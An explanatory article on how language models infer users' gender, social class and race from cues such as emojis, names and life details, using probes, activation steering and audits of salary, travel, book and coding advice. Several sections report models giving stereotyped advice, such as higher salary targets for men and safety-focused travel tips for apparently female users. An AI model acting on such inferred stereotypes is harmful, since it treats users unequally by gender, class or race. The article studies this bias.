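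Researchers can look for an open model's estimate of a user's demographics without asking the model. They train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts an attribute from the model's activations, which are the lists of numbers that represent text inside the model. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) describes probes trained on prompts in which users stated their demographics. In four open models, these probes also detected gender and race from names, broadly in line with census data, and their estimates from occupations correlated with workforce statistics.

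In another informal experiment from August 2026, the researcher who tested the story characters measured which parts of a message change these estimates. They edited 48 everyday messages one feature at a time to make 520 pairs, then applied probes to Llama 3.2 3B. Adding or removing a single emoji changed the predicted gender in 15% of the relevant pairs, and the version with the emoji was always the one predicted female. Luxury terms such as "five-star" changed the predicted social class in 6 of 10 pairs, but budget terms such as "cheapest" did so in 1 of 16. More complex grammar tended to raise the education estimate. Three other open models showed very similar patterns.

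The gender probe started from a strong male default, which makes its percentages easy to misread:

| Message | Probability that the user is male | Log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral question | 94% | 2.75 |
| Mentions being a dad of three | 99.6% | 5.5 |
| Mentions being a mum of three | 50% | 0 |

The mother's and father's messages each moved the log-odds by 2.75, in opposite directions. The mother's message brought the estimate only to 50% because the estimate started so far towards male. Emojis moved the log-odds by 0.62 on average, enough to lower an estimate of 94% to about 89%.

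The probe may also be responding partly to any male word in the message, rather than only to the user's gender. It gave a 97% probability of a male user for a message that mentioned "my husband", and 95% for one that mentioned "my wife". These are single phrases, so the small difference may mean little.

### Changing the estimate without changing the prompt

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. To test whether the model's estimate of the user affects its answer, researchers can change the activations directly, a method called steering.

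In one example, a user asked Llama 3.2 3B how to stay calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight. The probe gave an 88% probability that the user was male. Adding an emoji changed the estimate to 90% female, and the answer focused more on anxiety and reassurance. The researcher then kept the emoji but steered the estimate back towards male, and the focus on anxiety disappeared.

Steering Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo-2 7B toward a higher estimate of the user's social class increased their salary recommendations by 141%. An increase of that size would turn $60,000 into about $145,000.

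In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied the same link more systematically. They measured how information about the user changed a model's internal estimate, and how changing that estimate affected the answer. The estimate had a causal effect on the answer in every model they tested.

Prompts alone cannot establish this. An emoji changes the apparent mood and formality of a message as well as the user's apparent gender, so any of these could explain a different answer. Steering keeps every word the same, so the change in activations must have caused the difference. The steering result is also stronger evidence than the regression by Tonneau and colleagues, which showed only a correlation between a model's guesses about race and its advice.

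However, the activations that represent gender may also represent other things. In the experiment with edited messages, emojis changed the predicted mood in half the pairs, so steering towards "male" might also have made the user seem calmer. The researcher also steered the estimate to 99.8% male, well beyond the original 88%. A better test would return it to 88% and compare the result with an equally large change to the activations in an unrelated direction. The 141% increase may also come from a larger change in activations than any real message would produce, so it doesn't show how much salary advice varies in ordinary use.

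### A tenfold difference in inferred income

Outsiders cannot steer closed models, so the researcher tested GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 through ordinary conversations. One user mentioned Aspen and boarding school, while the other mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Both then asked the same salary question. The researcher asked the model to estimate each user's income only after that question.

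| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Wealthier user | Poorer user | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated current income | $800,000–$1 million | About $85,000 | About 9 to 12 |
| Recommended salary | $147,500 | $145,000 | 1.02 |

The salary advice for the two users differed by $2,500, or 1.7%. If it had risen in proportion to estimated income, the advice to the wealthier user would have been to request well over $1 million. Claude's income estimates also differed far more than its advice. GPT would not estimate an income, but it identified Aspen and boarding school as relevant cues.

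Gemini may not have estimated either income until the researcher asked. By then, the conversation included the salary question and Gemini's answer, which could have influenced the estimate. That might explain why it estimated a fairly high income of $85,000 for someone who struggled to heat an apartment.

The researcher also asked about chest symptoms under six names. In all 40 responses, the models took the symptoms seriously and recommended a medical evaluation. This is reassuring, but with only 40 responses, the true rate of dismissive answers could still be as high as about 7%.

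### Why book and travel advice changed more

Recommendations for books and travel changed with much smaller cues. A cheerful, informal request with an emoji was more likely to get romances and romantic comedies, while a blunt request was more likely to get science fiction and thrillers. When asked afterwards, the models consistently described the cheerful user as probably a woman. Travel advice for feminine-seeming users focused more on safety and wellness, while advice for masculine-seeming users focused more on adventure, surfing and nightlife, though the suggested destinations were sometimes similar.

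The researcher guesses that post-training leaves stereotypes in place but controls when models use them. Using a stereotype would look like discrimination in salary or medical advice but could pass as personalization in a recommendation for a novel.

But there are other explanations. Salary questions often have a market answer that doesn't depend on the user's background, so a model could ignore social class because it is irrelevant, whereas novel recommendations have no such answer. The mood of the cheerful message might also lead the model to recommend a romantic comedy, whatever gender it infers. The researcher acknowledges that the emoji is a confound.

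The cues also differed. The salary test used several messages about the user's life, while the book test used the style of one request. The published account doesn't give the number of runs for either test, so some of the differences may be noise.

The contrast between small and large models is also hard to interpret, because the researcher steered the small models but only changed the prompts of the large ones. The gap between the 141% and 1.7% differences may reflect the change in method as much as better post-training.

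A better test would use a high-stakes question that can't be answered with a market rate, such as whether to leave a secure job for a start-up. The researcher could ask this question, a salary question and a request to recommend a novel after each of the same two conversations, one about wealth and one about poverty. If the start-up advice stayed the same while the book recommendations changed, the researcher's guess would become more plausible. But different start-up advice might also be reasonable, because the wealthier user can afford to take more risk.

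### When a model recognizes race

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that post-training can suppress a stereotype only in certain contexts. When Llama 3 70B was asked directly whether it agreed with statements linking "black" to weapons, guilt or negative qualities, the share of stereotyped answers fell from 49.6% before post-training to 8.1% after. In a word association test, the share rose from 64.1% to 91.4%.

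When the association test used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of "black" and "white", 38.5% of the post-trained model's answers followed the stereotype, compared with the 50% expected if it had no preference. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model avoids stereotypes when it recognizes that a prompt is about race, but often reads "black" and "white" in the association test as colours.

They tested this explanation in the smaller Llama 3 8B by replacing its activations for "black" and "white" with activations from a prompt that was clearly about race. Stereotyped answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. This supports the idea that recognizing race can reduce a stereotyped answer. It is weaker evidence for their broader conclusion that post-training increases implicit racial bias, because a model that reads "black" as a colour may link it to negative words through colour symbolism. When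 the prompt explicitly mentioned colour, the rate of stereotyped answers was 93.6%, almost the same as in the original word test.

### Demographic details in reasoning and final answers

Some models write out their reasoning before the final answer, so researchers can also look there for demographic inferences. Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B 1,055 programming problems. They used 18 descriptions of the user, who was a junior or senior developer from Brazil, India or Spain, and a man, a woman or non-binary. A neutral version left out the description.

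The table shows how often the reasoning and the final answers contained each type of demographic detail.

| Detail | Gemini, reasoning | Gemini, answer | GPT-OSS, reasoning | GPT-OSS, answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nationality | 30.2% | 8.6% | 70.1% | 16.7% |
| Gender | 12.3% | 9.5% | 31.1% | 0.9% |
| Experience | 41.1% | 24.9% | 31.0% | 0.1% |
| Text in the user's presumed language | 9.9% | 32.5% | 1.4% | 25.3% |

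Checking only the final answers would miss most of GPT-OSS's references to gender. But a reference in the reasoning doesn't prove that gender affected the code, since the model may just be repeating the prompt. Gupta and colleagues chose the prompt format that produced the most demographic references, so the percentages may overstate how often such references occur in ordinary use.

Compared with the neutral prompt, descriptions of the user lowered Gemini's average accuracy from 67.6% to 66.0% but raised GPT-OSS's from 36.7% to 41.2%. After correction, only one of Gemini's 18 differences was significant, while all 18 of GPT-OSS's were.

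Missing answers may explain most of the GPT-OSS result. The model gave no usable answer to 275 neutral prompts, compared with an average of 203 prompts for each description. The published accuracy figures match whole numbers of correct answers out of all 1,055 problems, so missing answers seem to count as wrong. Among usable answers, accuracy was about 49.6% with the neutral prompt and 51.0% with a description.

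Averaged over nationality and experience, Gemini solved 66.1% of problems for men and 66.0% for women, while GPT-OSS solved 40.9% and 41.5%. Gender often appeared in both models' reasoning, but it made little difference to whether the code worked.

### Why the salary audit seems to disagree

The test in which Gemini gave nearly equal salary advice differs in almost every important respect from the preregistered audit by Born and colleagues, in which all four models set higher salary targets for men, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

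| | Informal experiment | Preregistered audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B |
| Attribute | Social class | Gender |
| Cue | Earlier messages about the user's life | First name and pronouns |
| Job level | Not stated; advice near $145,000 | Professional and managerial |
| Sample size | Not stated | 20,000 queries per model |

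Gemini 3.1 Pro's $2,500 difference is larger than the $1,594 gap for Llama 3.3 70B in the audit. It looks negligible only when compared with a tenfold difference in estimated income. A test would need about 250 independent answers per user to have an 80% chance of detecting a $2,500 gap if individual salary answers had a standard deviation of $10,000.

The $15,915 gap for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is much harder to reconcile with the idea that post-training keeps stereotypes out of salary advice. Claude Opus 5 may have better safeguards, or it may respond to gender but not to class. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended salary ranges about $54,000 wide for women and $61,000 wide for men, so the prompts left a lot of room for different targets. Gender might affect the advice less for a job with a narrower market range.

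Running the audit's prompts on the newer models would show whether the gender gap has shrunk. Adding the conversations about wealth and poverty to the same prompts would show whether class affects the advice less than gender does.
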